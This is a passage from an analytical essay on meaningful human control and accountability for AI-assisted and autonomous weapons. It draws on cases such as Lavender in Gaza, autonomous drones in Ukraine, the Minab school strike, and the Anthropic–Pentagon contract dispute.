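They also want accountability to reach the organisations that produce a system, although they think primary accountability may lie with the person whose action ties the system together. In the truck strike, that would be the approver. Article 36 (2016), in a background paper by Moyes, similarly expects investigators to start from that person's judgment, even if the fault turns out to lie elsewhere. This is sensible as long as the investigators also look beyond the approver.

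None of this requires a person to approve every target, since a single judgment can cover an attack on several targets. Roff and Moyes object to a machine that moves from one attack to the next without a new human judgment. On their view, approval of each engagement isn't always necessary for control, and the button example shows that it isn't enough either.

### Sharkey's five levels

The scale on which the truck's approver came out in the middle is one that Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) adapted from Noel Sharkey, a roboticist and chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, gives these levels:

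1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. A program lists targets, and a person chooses which to attack.
3. A program selects a target, and a person must approve it.
4. A program selects a target, and a person has a limited time to veto the attack.
5. A program selects a target and attacks without human involvement.

Sharkey considers level 1 ideal and level 2 acceptable if the person really deliberates. He rejects the other three, so he would reject the truck's approval step no matter how conscientious the approver was.

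His reason is psychological. When people think quickly and automatically, they settle on an answer, suppress doubt and overlook what evidence is missing. Slower deliberation needs time and attention, which stress can easily take away. In one of his examples, which is close to the plumber's case, an observer sees people loading muckrakes onto a truck and infers from fragments of evidence that they are loading rifles.

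A flat ban on level 3 goes further than the experiments justify. Sharkey cites Cummings's Tomahawk experiment, but the Australian trainees, who could see the object, seemed to take little notice of the software's labels. The levels are defined by who proposes a target and what happens if the human does nothing, and they leave out how much time the human has and what the human can see. An approver at level 3 with ten minutes of live video might judge better than one at level 2 with ten seconds and a ranked list. Sharkey warns that people tend to accept whatever is at the top of such a list.

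The five conditions at the end of his paper are more useful than the levels. He wants the person to be fully aware of the target area, be able to notice changes since the attack was planned, take an active mental part in the decision, have time to deliberate about the target and the likely harm, and have a quick way to call the attack off.

### Lavender

The best-known test of these ideas is an Israeli program called Lavender. The journalist Yuval Abraham described it in +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender used surveillance data to score almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. It learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then looked for those characteristics in other people. Four of the officers said it had marked about 37,000 Palestinians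 as suspected militants.

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender had classified 90 percent of them correctly. The army then approved sweeping use of its output. Officers did not have to examine the underlying intelligence or ask why the program had selected someone, and the sources said they were in effect told to treat its output as an order. One source reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was male.

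If the error rate in the sample held for the whole list, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it. If the sample had 300 names, the true number might be anywhere from about 2,500 to 5,000. At 20 seconds per name, one officer could get through the whole list in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts.

More time would help only if the officer had something to check. Confirming that a target is male catches cases where Lavender has marked a woman. However diligent the officer is, it can't catch a man wrongly marked as a militant, which is presumably the more common error.

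On this account, the approval fails most of Roff and Moyes's requirements. A human took a positive action, but without seeing why the program had selected the target, or on what evidence. The information could also be out of date by the time of the strike. The army preferred to bomb these men at home, usually at night, and used other software to learn when they had arrived. Sometimes the bomb fell when the target wasn't in the house, and nobody had checked in real time. An officer who approved a name in the morning therefore hadn't assessed who or what would be in the building that night.

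Humans may still have been in control. Somebody read the results of the sample, knew that about one name in ten was wrong, and decided to go ahead. Two of the sources said the army also decided it was permissible to kill 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. These decisions determined who died far more than the 20-second reviews did, and the people who made them had days to think. Anyone investigating who had real control over the bombing would look at these decisions first.

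### The denial, and what came later

The Israeli military, the IDF, rejected this account in a statement to the *Guardian*. It said that the "system" was simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives it could attack. It denied using AI to identify militants or predict who is one. It said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and that its procedures require an individual assessment of expected civilian harm.

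Part of the disagreement could come from the difference between rules and practice, since officers may skip an independent examination during a bombing campaign even if a directive requires it. But +972's sources also said that no such requirement existed, so the two accounts can't both be entirely right. The denial about prediction is hard to reconcile with footage +972 obtained of a 2023 lecture, in which the head of an Israeli military AI centre described a tool that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants.

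The 20-second figure is widely cited but comes from one anonymous officer describing his or her own habits. Fortune (2024) repeated the magazine's findings but couldn't verify them, and Kahn and colleagues think the figure is probably wrong. The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025) reported a 20-second review for what the army calls "time constrained targets", and that Israel routinely ran its AI systems at confidence levels as low as 80 percent. That review may be a different stage of the process, so the report makes the original claim more plausible but doesn't confirm it.

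Other reporting has mostly added to the concern. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the army used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. In a later +972 Magazine interview, *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, Abraham said that for many months the only check on a target's identity was confirming their sex, longer than the "first weeks" his article had emphasised.

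RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that the AI tools seem to have served speed more than accuracy, but that outsiders can't fully assess the claims without access to the systems. Some of the dispute should be easy to settle. If the army's computers recorded when officers opened and approved each file, an independent body could calculate the average review time.

### How a weak check can make things worse

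*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) gives a reason to doubt that even a 20-second review is better than none. Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight in civilian government, not war, and argues that they have two flaws.

Policies that require human oversight fail partly because people mostly can't do what the policies ask of them, for the kinds of reasons that experiments on automation bias suggest. They also fail because the promise of oversight makes a flawed system look safe. Agencies adopt software they would otherwise struggle to justify, and when it does harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the human who was supposed to catch the error.

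In the earlier example of 1,000 proposed targets, reviewers who caught 30 percent of the errors cut the number of wrong strikes from 100 to 70. But if their presence persuades a commander to accept 2,000 proposals, they will let through 140 wrong strikes, so more people will die by mistake than if the army had struck the original 1,000 targets without review, even though each strike is less likely to be wrong. If the commander would have accepted all 2,000 proposals anyway, the reviewers will have reduced the number of wrong strikes from 200 to 140.

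Green would require an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that using it is appropriate and that evidence supports the proposed form of oversight. The public would then review the agency's case democratically. In the truck example, before the army put anyone at the desk, it would have had to test whether people can tell pipes from rockets in thirty seconds. Secrecy would make public review difficult, though a parliamentary committee might be able to do some of it.

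Americans for Responsible Innovation similarly argued in 2026 that supervision turns into rubber-stamping under combat conditions. The group wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement, with waivers for commanders and exceptions for urgent defence. It says that people can't form even a minimal picture of a situation in under about three seconds, and that extra time brings diminishing returns after about seven. One of its sources for this is a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars, but understanding a road is a different task from deciding whether a man is a militant.

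The proposal also fits poorly with the group's own statement, in its discussion of the Patriot accidents, that the difference between automatic and manual operation becomes meaningless at ten seconds or less. The group concedes that five seconds guarantees nothing by itself and calls the delay a precondition for oversight. But a legal minimum can easily become a defence. The truck's approver had six times the minimum and a Lavender reviewer reportedly had four times, so an army could truthfully say that both had exceeded the legal standard. The group's other proposal, which would make vendors document training data and known failures before a sale, seems more promising because it would give the buyer and the approver something to check.

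In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, Elke Schwarz (2026) argues that "responsible AI" is an elastic label, and that work under it concentrates on what a system needs to comply with the law. She understands responsibility as a relationship in which one person answers to another and treats those affected as human beings rather than data points. An approval step could pass every legal review and still leave the plumber's family with nobody who answers to them.

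### Two objections to the phrase

Many people accept that someone who just presses a button isn't in control, but think "meaningful human control" is a poor name for what's missing. The most common complaint is that "meaningful" is too vague. *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* says nobody knows what the concept means in practice. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noticed that the phrase had spread without its original ending, "over individual attacks", so people could apply it to a weapon, to some of its functions or to each attack. Holland Michel (2026), in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, points out that some people think it requires a hand on the trigger, while others think an engineer can provide some of the control by writing code years earlier.

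Moyes replied in 2016 that "appropriate", "effective" and "sufficient" are no clearer, because they also leave open how much control is enough, and that governments would have to define the elements of control whichever word they chose. In remarks to the CCW in 2015, Article 36 had pointed out that some of the states complaining of vagueness were promising that weapons would always be under human control, and argued that they should therefore be able to explain how they kept that promise.

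That is a fair answer to those governments, but it doesn't set a threshold. Roff and Moyes accept that what is sufficient will be a political choice, and their list doesn't settle whether thirty seconds is enough. Amoroso and Tamburrini try to fill this gap with "if-then" rules, which would set the level of human control the law requires based on the mission, the place and how the weapon works. States would still have to agree on the rules, but a soldier could at least find out which one applied.

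The other complaint is about the word "control", which the United States would replace with "judgment". Holland Michel keeps "control" but worries that someone can have the equipment to exercise it without thinking, like a supervisor who never touches the kill switch. He proposes "mindful" control, in which the user is present, undistracted and aware of their own biases. He also cites Toby Drinkall of the Oxford Internet Institute, who would replace "control" with "deliberation".

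Moyes's paper points out that people need some form of control to act on their judgment, which is a good reason not to drop "control" altogether. If an officer correctly decides that a strike is unlawful but can't stop it, the civilians still die. Holland Michel is right about the opposite case, in which an officer could stop the strike but never considers whether to. A real approval requires an officer who both considers whether the strike should go ahead and can stop it.

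Holland Michel proposes that investigators ask whether the user was attentive, acted deliberately and neither trusted nor dismissed the AI blindly. These questions are reasonable when the user had time to think. But if investigators put them only to the truck's approver, who had thirty seconds, the lack of time would look like a lapse of concentration. He also says that a mindful act can't be rushed, and suggests interfaces that make users check other sources before approving an attack. So investigators who applied his standard properly would also have to question whoever designed the desk.

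### What an inspector could ask

An inspector with access to the logs, the staff and the software could learn a good deal about any approval step from five questions:

- How much time does the approver actually have for each target, and what else are they doing? The inspector should take the figure from the logs, since the manual may describe a quieter day.
- What can the approver see apart from the machine's conclusion? Useful answers include the original video, the reasons for the label, the age of the intelligence and the mistakes the software is known to make.
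- Can the approver refuse, or ask for more time, without anyone's permission, and does the attack then stop? If a superior can simply send the target to the next desk, the approver has given advice.
- How often do approvers refuse, and how often are they right to? A refusal rate near zero is a warning unless the software is superb, but a higher one could be random caution. The inspector could slip known errors into a training exercise and count how many the approvers catch.
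- What happens to people who refuse? If a refusal means a form, a call from an angry commander and a worse posting, while approval takes one click, approvers will learn to click.

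## How does responsibility change when the human moves from in the loop to on it or out of it?

An inspector can put those questions to an approver only if there is one. When a weapon fires unless someone stops it, or fires with nobody able to intervene, the inspector has to look for human decisions elsewhere. Comparing the same mission with a human in, on and out of the loop casts doubt on the common assumption that responsibility shrinks with each step away from the trigger.

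### One ship, three arrangements

Suppose a warship off a hostile coast detects a low, fast object on radar, 24 kilometres away. At 300 metres a second, it will reach the ship in 80 seconds. The ship's combat system labels it an anti-ship missile, but it is a friendly jet flying home with a broken transponder, the device that would have identified it.

With a human in the loop, the ship can fire interceptor missiles only if an officer consents. The system takes 15 seconds to label the contact, and an interceptor must launch within 40 seconds to meet a missile at a safe distance. The officer, who has the remaining 25 seconds to decide, consents, and the pilot dies.

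Refusing is much riskier here than it was for the truck's approver. If a missile would kill 40 sailors and the jet carries one pilot, an officer who wanted to minimise expected deaths would fire whenever the chance of a missile exceeded 1 in 41, or about 2.4 percent, and so would fire even when 95 percent sure that the contact was friendly. This ignores the chance that another weapon stops the missile later. Almost any officer would consent, so an inquiry can learn very little from the consent about how carefully this one looked. The people best placed to save the pilot were probably those who planned the jet's route home past a ship on alert.

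In the on-the-loop version, the ship relies on a close-in gun, which the captain switched to automatic that morning. The gun's radar picks up the jet at 6 kilometres, and the gun opens fire 14 seconds later, at 1.8 kilometres. A sailor at a console could press a button to hold fire but doesn't. The captain decided that the gun should shoot at whatever met its criteria, and engineers wrote the criteria. The sailor may have decided to let the gun fire, or may have made no decision at all.

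In the out-of-the-loop case, the captain tries to prevent the missile launch. The ship sends loitering munitions to circle over a strip of coast for two hours and dive at the kind of radar that guides anti-ship missiles. Nobody can call them back. One hits a fishing harbour's radar and kills the harbour master.

| | In the loop: interceptor missile | On the loop: close-in gun | Out of the loop: loitering munition |
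|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided, and when | The officer, seconds before launch | The captain, hours before; the sailor could still step in | The captain, up to two hours before |
| What they could know | A radar track, a label and any reports of friendly flights | Captain: the expected air traffic. Sailor: a track, for 14 seconds | Maps, intelligence and test results, but not who is at the harbour now |
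| What they could stop | This attack | Captain: the automatic mode. Sailor: this attack, if quick enough | Nothing after launch |
| Whom an inquiry would probably look at first | The officer | The sailor | The captain |

The bottom row is a guess. It assumes that investigators work backwards from the death to the last human who could have prevented it, as Elish and Hwang found with air crashes. Investigators who did this would blame the sailor. With the loitering munition, they would blame the captain, because nobody acts after the captain.

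### Decisions that move earlier

The captain never saw the harbour master but had considerable influence over whether he died. Suppose the strip contains three civilian radars, and the munitions' software mistakes a civilian radar for a military one 10 percent of the time. If the munitions encounter all three, the chance of at least one wrong attack is about 27 percent. The captain could cut that to 10 percent by redrawing the strip to exclude the harbour and a nearby airfield, where two of the radars stand. Launching at night, when the harbour office is empty, might save the harbour master even if the radar is destroyed.

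Engineers also influence the outcome. Halving the software's error rate would cut the risk for the original strip to about 14 percent. If testers never tried the software on a harbour radar, the captain has no error rate to plan with and may not know there is a problem.

Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* describes a chain of embedded judgments. Developers choose the training data and design the operator's screen. Commanders decide whether to use the weapon, set limits on its area, targets and flight time, and oversee training, maintenance and software updates. Operators guide, watch and stop the weapon. The article argues that a commander's limits can matter more than a last-minute intervention, and that commanders need to know how the weapon tends to fail but don't need to write code, just as they don't need to know the physics of a bomb.

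Spreading judgment along a chain also makes it easier for everyone to blame someone else, a problem Hathaway and Khan described in ordinary airstrikes. As a partial answer, Just Security proposes that states specify where, when and by whom judgment is exercised. A navy that followed this advice would record, before the munitions left the ship, who accepted the 10 percent error rate and who drew the strip. Without that record, "embedded judgment" could easily mean that many people had some influence and none has to explain it.

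### The test near Bakhmut

Weapons with nobody in the loop have apparently killed people in Ukraine on at least two occasions. In June 2026, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a Ukrainian drone company, told *New Scientist* about a trial held two years earlier. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* reports that his company's drones went to the front line in what he called "Terminator Mode". Ten flew towards an area near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy whatever they found. They sent back no video, and nobody could contact them. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI controlled terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* reports that people later flew piloted drones over the area and concluded that the victims were "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

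If Kokhanovskyy's description is right, these weapons were about as autonomous as a weapon can be, since humans chose only where and when to use them. There seem to have been few limits on what the drones could target, because he said that "everything it sees will be killed".

The evidence is thin, however, because the press accounts are based on the interview and Kokhanovskyy sells drones. Small Wars Journal adds that Ukraine's rules currently prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage, that he thinks those rules should change, and that he is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that needs humans only at the last step. So he has a commercial reason to describe the trial as a success. It would be an odd story to invent, though, because people would ask who allowed the trial.

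The person publicly associated with the test is therefore the man who made the drones, and only because he chose to talk about it. Someone in the armed forces presumably agreed to the mission. Investigators would most want to question that officer, and they would have little other evidence. There is no video, so nobody can establish whether the two soldiers were fighting, wounded or trying to surrender when the drones reached them.

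### The gas station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a gas station in the city of Zaporizhzhia, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48. The main account is Kramer's (2026) *New York Times* report, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, which draws on Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage.

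They told Kramer that human operators had programmed the drone to fly to that gas station. It navigated by comparing the ground below with stored images. Once it got close, it was supposed to choose its exact target by itself, most likely the propane tanks, which it had learned to recognise.

Several clues suggest the drones were autonomous. They had cameras but no antennas, and the fatal one was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. Investigators found small Nvidia computers inside drones of this type, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the part was one of its Jetson Orin modules. A missing antenna doesn't prove autonomy by itself, because some drones are controlled through a fibre-optic cable and others fly to preset coordinates. The code is better evidence. Ukrainian officials said the module was unencrypted, so they could read which kinds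 of target the drone had been trained to attack.

Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary by the Russian news site, points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people doesn't appear in the article. The reporters saw two other drones that had failed to explode. Most of the evidence comes from one side in the war. Still, the evidence is consistent, and it seems likely that nobody was flying the drone.

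It is less clear that the software's choice of target killed anyone. According to Kramer, the drone crashed into a wall while heading for the gas station, and the shrapnel killed the victims. A drone flying to preset coordinates could have hit the same wall and killed the same people. So the strike is good evidence that Russia is using weapons with nobody in the loop, but we can learn little from it about what happens when such a weapon picks the wrong target.

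Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, asks who intended these deaths, given that the operators selected a category of target and not a victim. This is hard to answer for the Bakhmut drones, which were given little more than an area of ground. It is easier for Zaporizhzhia, because somebody chose this gas station, in a city where people live. If the station had no military use, attacking it was wrong no matter what steered the drone, and the person who chose it made the decision that matters most.

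Nobody has publicly identified the officer who entered the destination. Kramer's report names no Russian operator, unit or commander, but it does name Nvidia, the maker of the module, which costs only a few hundred dollars. Nvidia said that the module is a consumer-grade product, that the company doesn't sell it in Russia, and that resellers make it widely available.

Even if a named Russian soldier had approved the strike, the families in Zaporizhzhia would be no closer to questioning anyone. They lack a forum that can make the Russian army produce its records.

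### Wood's challenge to the ranking

Responsibility for a weapon with nobody in the loop might still be clear if people make the important decisions before launch. Wood (2026) defends this view in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, using Sean Welsh's distinction between the "firing loop", in which a weapon carries out its rules, and the "policy loop", in which people set them. Wood thinks meaningful control depends on the policy loop.

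His main example is an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibrations. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer or a large farm vehicle. A competent commander therefore keeps it away from building sites and farmland, or uses it at night, when enemy tanks are out and farmers are asleep. The commander can also require a match from several sensors before the weapon attacks, or load a list of markings that identify what it must not strike. Each limit rules out some possible mistakes. If the commander wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in one grid square, and the weapon does so, it has extended the commander's will as a grenade or an artillery shell does.

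If the weapon hits a bulldozer anyway, Wood compares the commander to a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing, knowing that civilians might be inside. If they are, the soldier has lost control of the outcome but not of the weapon, and still has to answer for throwing it. Wood argues that people never fully control outcomes, so requiring them to would rule out almost everything, including firing a rifle on a windy day.

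He contrasts these "will-extending" systems with "will-offloading" ones, his main example being decision-support software. In Wood's view, a person who simply defers to a recommendation stops acting as a moral agent, and he calls such people "meat-robots pressing buttons". He concedes that good design and training can prevent this. But his view reverses the usual ranking, since the truck's approver, who is in the loop, may have contributed less judgment than a captain who spends an evening working out where to send a munition that nobody can recall.

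This seems right about the captain's evening, but it isn't quite fair to compare a careful commander with a careless approver, as Wood does. A commander can also offload judgment, for instance by clicking to accept the search area that software recommends. And an approver with ten minutes and good video can extend their own will by refusing.

Wood also sets a low bar for control. On his account, someone who fires a gun blindly into the air still has meaningful control of it and is using that control with gross negligence. This is a sensible way to decide whom to blame, but control in this sense does little to protect the people the bullets could hit. Whoever launched the Bakhmut drones apparently wanted everything in one area dead, and the drones did what that person intended. On Wood's view, that person is clearly responsible, but a wounded soldier in the area would still have died.

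Wood's argument has conditions that the two Ukrainian cases do not easily meet. He assumes the people using the weapon are trying to obey the law, excludes weapons that keep learning in the field, and requires users to understand what a weapon can't do. He also says his argument is not a case for using such weapons.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz worries instead about proof. Once jamming cuts a drone's link, only what people did before launch can count towards their responsibility, and nobody can verify what the drone saw. He thinks prosecutors are unlikely to charge a commander whose weapon kills unforeseeably while nobody can observe it. Wood could reply that a commander who had no idea what the weapon might hit shouldn't have launched it. But to test whether the commander took reasonable care, an investigator needs to know what the weapon did, and a drone that records nothing destroys most of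 that evidence when it explodes.

### Command instead of control

Some military researchers would give up the word "control" for a different reason. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, argue that the word implies machines with little autonomy and people who micromanage them. They start from Australian military doctrine, which treats control as a fairly narrow authority over how others carry out orders. Command is broader and includes responsibility, authority, accountability, decision-making and leadership.

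Hepworth and colleagues want to extend to machines the practice of mission command, which goes back to the Prussian army. The commander explains the purpose of an operation, the result they want and how much risk they will accept, then trusts subordinates to work out the details. For example, a captain might tell a lieutenant to stop missile launches from a stretch of coast for two hours without harming the fishing port, and let the lieutenant choose the targets.

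The appeal of this approach for accountability is that the person who set the mission must answer for what happens, even if nobody was controlling the weapon at the time.

But mission command works partly because the lieutenant is a person. A lieutenant who finds children playing beside the radar can understand that the captain wouldn't want it attacked, even though the order didn't mention children. The lieutenant can also refuse, report back and give evidence to an inquiry. Hepworth and colleagues recognise that machines meet several principles of mission command only in some contexts. Until machines can do more of this, a captain who gives one a mission has to anticipate what a lieutenant would have noticed on the spot. The captain therefore has to set tighter limits on area, time and target than for a human subordinate, and is responsible for more of what happens.

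### Is the supervisor the worst placed?

Of the people in the ship example, the sailor beside the automatic gun is arguably in the most unfair position. The captain chose the settings and had hours to think about them. The officer who approves interceptors has little time, but must at least make a decision. The sailor didn't choose the settings, has 14 seconds to intervene, and may have watched an empty screen for most of a shift. If the sailor does nothing, the gun fires, and an inquiry can treat the sailor's inaction as a failure to act even if the sailor never noticed the jet.

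The log is also poor evidence of what the sailor did. An officer who approves a strike has at least acted at an identifiable moment. If the sailor never presses the button, the log looks the same whether the sailor studied the track and judged it hostile, hesitated, or was looking the other way.

According to Just Security, operators have, in some ways, the least control of anyone involved in a weapon's life cycle. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, finds a similar danger when drone swarms are used in disaster response. Operators may keep formal responsibility while losing the practical ability to interrupt the system, and they can become moral crumple zones unless an organisation assigns responsibility explicitly.

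But a supervisor can still stop the weapon if things change after launch, however well the captain planned. A fishing boat may drift into the area, or a soldier may put his hands up. Somebody watching the Bakhmut drones' video could have called off an attack on a surrendering man, and an inquiry would have had a recording to examine. Even a supervisor who stopped only one wrong attack in five would do better than a human out of the loop, who can stop none. Supervision does harm only if it leads commanders to use the weapon in riskier places, as Green fears with human oversight in general.

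Supervision isn't always hopeless, either. Someone overseeing one slow drone above an empty road, with several minutes to act, might be better placed than the person who approved the strike on the truck.

I think both sides are right, because a supervisor can be well worth having even if they are the worst person to blame.

The sailor's responsibility depends on what information reached the console and when. If an air controller had announced a friendly jet with a broken transponder 40 seconds before the gun fired, a sailor who didn't press the button would have a lot to explain. If no warning came, the captain has more to explain than the sailor, for leaving the gun on automatic while friendly jets were in the air.

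## What does it prove when officials say that a human made the final decision?

When the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. They used Palantir's Maven Smart System, software that combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence, suggests and ranks targets, and helps match weapons to them. It reportedly also draws on Claude, a language model made by Anthropic.

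Admiral Brad Cooper heads US Central Command, which ran the campaign. In a video on 11 March, he praised the speed of such tools. He added that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot", what to spare and when to fire, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*. In April he told a Pentagon briefing that humans were "always in the loop", as The Morung Express' *US highlights AI use in Iran operations* reports.

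If Cooper was right, a person approved every American attack in the campaign. But he didn't say who approved them, how long these people had, what they could see apart from Maven's suggestions, or how often they rejected one. The "final decision" might be one person's consent to one engagement, or a commander's signature on a list of several hundred targets. The officer in Gaza who reportedly spent 20 seconds on each name from Lavender and the person who approved the strike on the plumber's truck also made final decisions.

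The pace of the campaign doesn't show how carefully people reviewed the targets. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but the time available for each depends on how many teams shared the work. If each team worked twelve hours, forty teams would have had about 29 minutes per target, and five teams would have had less than four. Central Command has published the number of targets but not the number of reviewers, and people may have checked many of the targets before the war.

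### The school in Minab

The places American missiles hit that day included the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, a city in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission reported that two cruise missiles killed 157 people there, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives 156 dead, including 120 children. A UN communication in July cited information that at least 168 people had died, and Vision of Humanity puts the toll at 175.

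The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The fullest public account of what went wrong comes from a Bloomberg investigation in September, which cited people involved in the Pentagon's unreleased internal review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises the investigation for a partisan newsletter. By 2017, it seems, the school had been cut off from the base by walls and given separate entrances. A satellite image from 2018 showed a soccer pitch and playground markings. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but logged them in a system that didn't connect to the main intelligence database, where the site was still listed as a military facility.

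Reports in March blamed people for this. According to Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic’s battle with the Pentagon*, the *New York Times* reported a preliminary Pentagon finding that the United States was at fault and that outdated targeting data may have been the cause. A guest on Science Friday said officials also told the *Times* that AI was probably not to blame.

A week later, Albergotti (2026) drew on former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign to explain, in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, how the error could have survived so long. Central Command has built up its list of fixed targets over decades, and military lawyers scrutinise it. Reviewers look at each target again in the day or two before a strike. If something seems odd, they can ask for software that compares old and new satellite images in detail. It is unclear whether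 anyone did so for Minab, and a reviewer with only outdated information would have had little reason to ask.

Albergotti was probably too confident in arguing that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since an internet search could have turned up the school. In November the AI evaluator Vals found that the model Claude Opus 5.5 marked an Iranian primary school as a military target in 69 to 72 percent of simulated trials, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (2026). The simulation can't show what any software did in February, but it does show that a capable model can make this kind of mistake.

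### What Bloomberg's sources added

Bloomberg's sources agreed that the records were out of date, but they said the software played a larger role. According to EconoTimes, they said that Maven had recommended the school site as a target for the first day, and that some Central Command personnel trusted its recommendations too much. Maven had also cut the time needed to prepare a list of proposed targets from hours to minutes.

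The sources also blamed staff cuts. Specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site. According to Erfan, the Pentagon had cut its staff for this work by roughly 90 percent on the orders of Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, and Central Command's own team had gone from ten people to one.

These findings undermine the simpler story that humans were at fault and AI played no part. People let the records go stale, Maven turned a stale record into a recommendation, and other people trusted the recommendation. But the findings don't support the newsletter's headline that the Pentagon blamed AI. Bloomberg described software that informed a human decision, and did not report that Maven ordered or carried out the attack.

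Some personnel reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was "not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike. After Minab, the company added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags errors that human reviewers have missed. So officers apparently relied on the software for a check that Palantir says it was not responsible for. Someone may have approved the strike in good faith, believing it was someone else's job to check whether the building was still military.

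A reviewer who reads the same record as the software can't correct an error in that record. Suppose that, of 1,000 proposed targets, 20 are wrong because the software misread a good record and another 20 because the record is out of date. Reviewers who compare each proposal with its record might catch 16 of the misreadings, but they would catch none of the outdated records, so they would approve 24 wrong targets. Giving them twice as long with the same file would barely help. To catch the outdated records, they would need a recent photograph or a colleague assigned to look for schools.

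### Nine months without a finding

The Pentagon opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, but it delayed a related intelligence review, according to CNN reporting in The Jerusalem Post (*Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). Lawmakers demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Officials told Bloomberg in September that the report had been nearly complete for months. In October, senior Pentagon officials reportedly planned to withhold it until after the midterm elections on 3 November (Common Dreams, 2026, *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids*).

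On 26 November, after the elections, O'Connor wrote that the findings were still unreleased. No disciplinary action has been publicly reported. Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and now uses more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*, but in September the military had still not officially accepted responsibility for the strike.

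According to EconoTimes, the UN mission saw reasonable grounds to treat the strike as the war crime of directing an attack at a civilian object. In Heller's view, someone who honestly mistook the school for a Guard facility did not commit that crime. A prosecutor might respond that people had ignored warnings, which some media reports allege, or ask a court to accept a lower standard of fault, as Bo would like. Either argument would depend on what particular people knew that morning, and the Pentagon hasn't said who they were.

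Nine months after the strike, the families have heard that humans make the final decisions, but not who made this one. So far, then, Minab looks more like shielding than scapegoating, though the investigation isn't over and the report may still name a culprit.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Before the war began, Anthropic and the Pentagon were arguing over how much human involvement a supplier could insist on. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to a court opinion described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), the company had loosened its terms for national security customers but still barred them from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or "lethal autonomous warfare". Early in 2026 Hegseth told his department that its AI contracts should permit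 "any lawful use". On 24 February he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company three days to agree, with the deadline falling the day before the war began. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

Anthropic said it supported military use of AI with two exceptions. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) stressed that Claude was already used extensively across the department, for work such as intelligence analysis and simulation. (The Trump administration calls the Department of Defense the Department of War.) He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. But he argued that the most advanced AI systems were "not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" (Fortune, 2026).

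The Pentagon denied wanting to do what Anthropic feared. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to Common Dreams. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose.

Anthropic and the Pentagon had a real disagreement, even though both disclaimed weapons with no human involved. American policy doesn't require a person to approve each attack, so a contract that allows any lawful use would allow some weapons that strike without approval. "Human involvement" is a much weaker condition than approval, because launching a weapon would count. Anthropic wanted the contract to set a limit that the law didn't, and the Pentagon objected to a supplier setting it.

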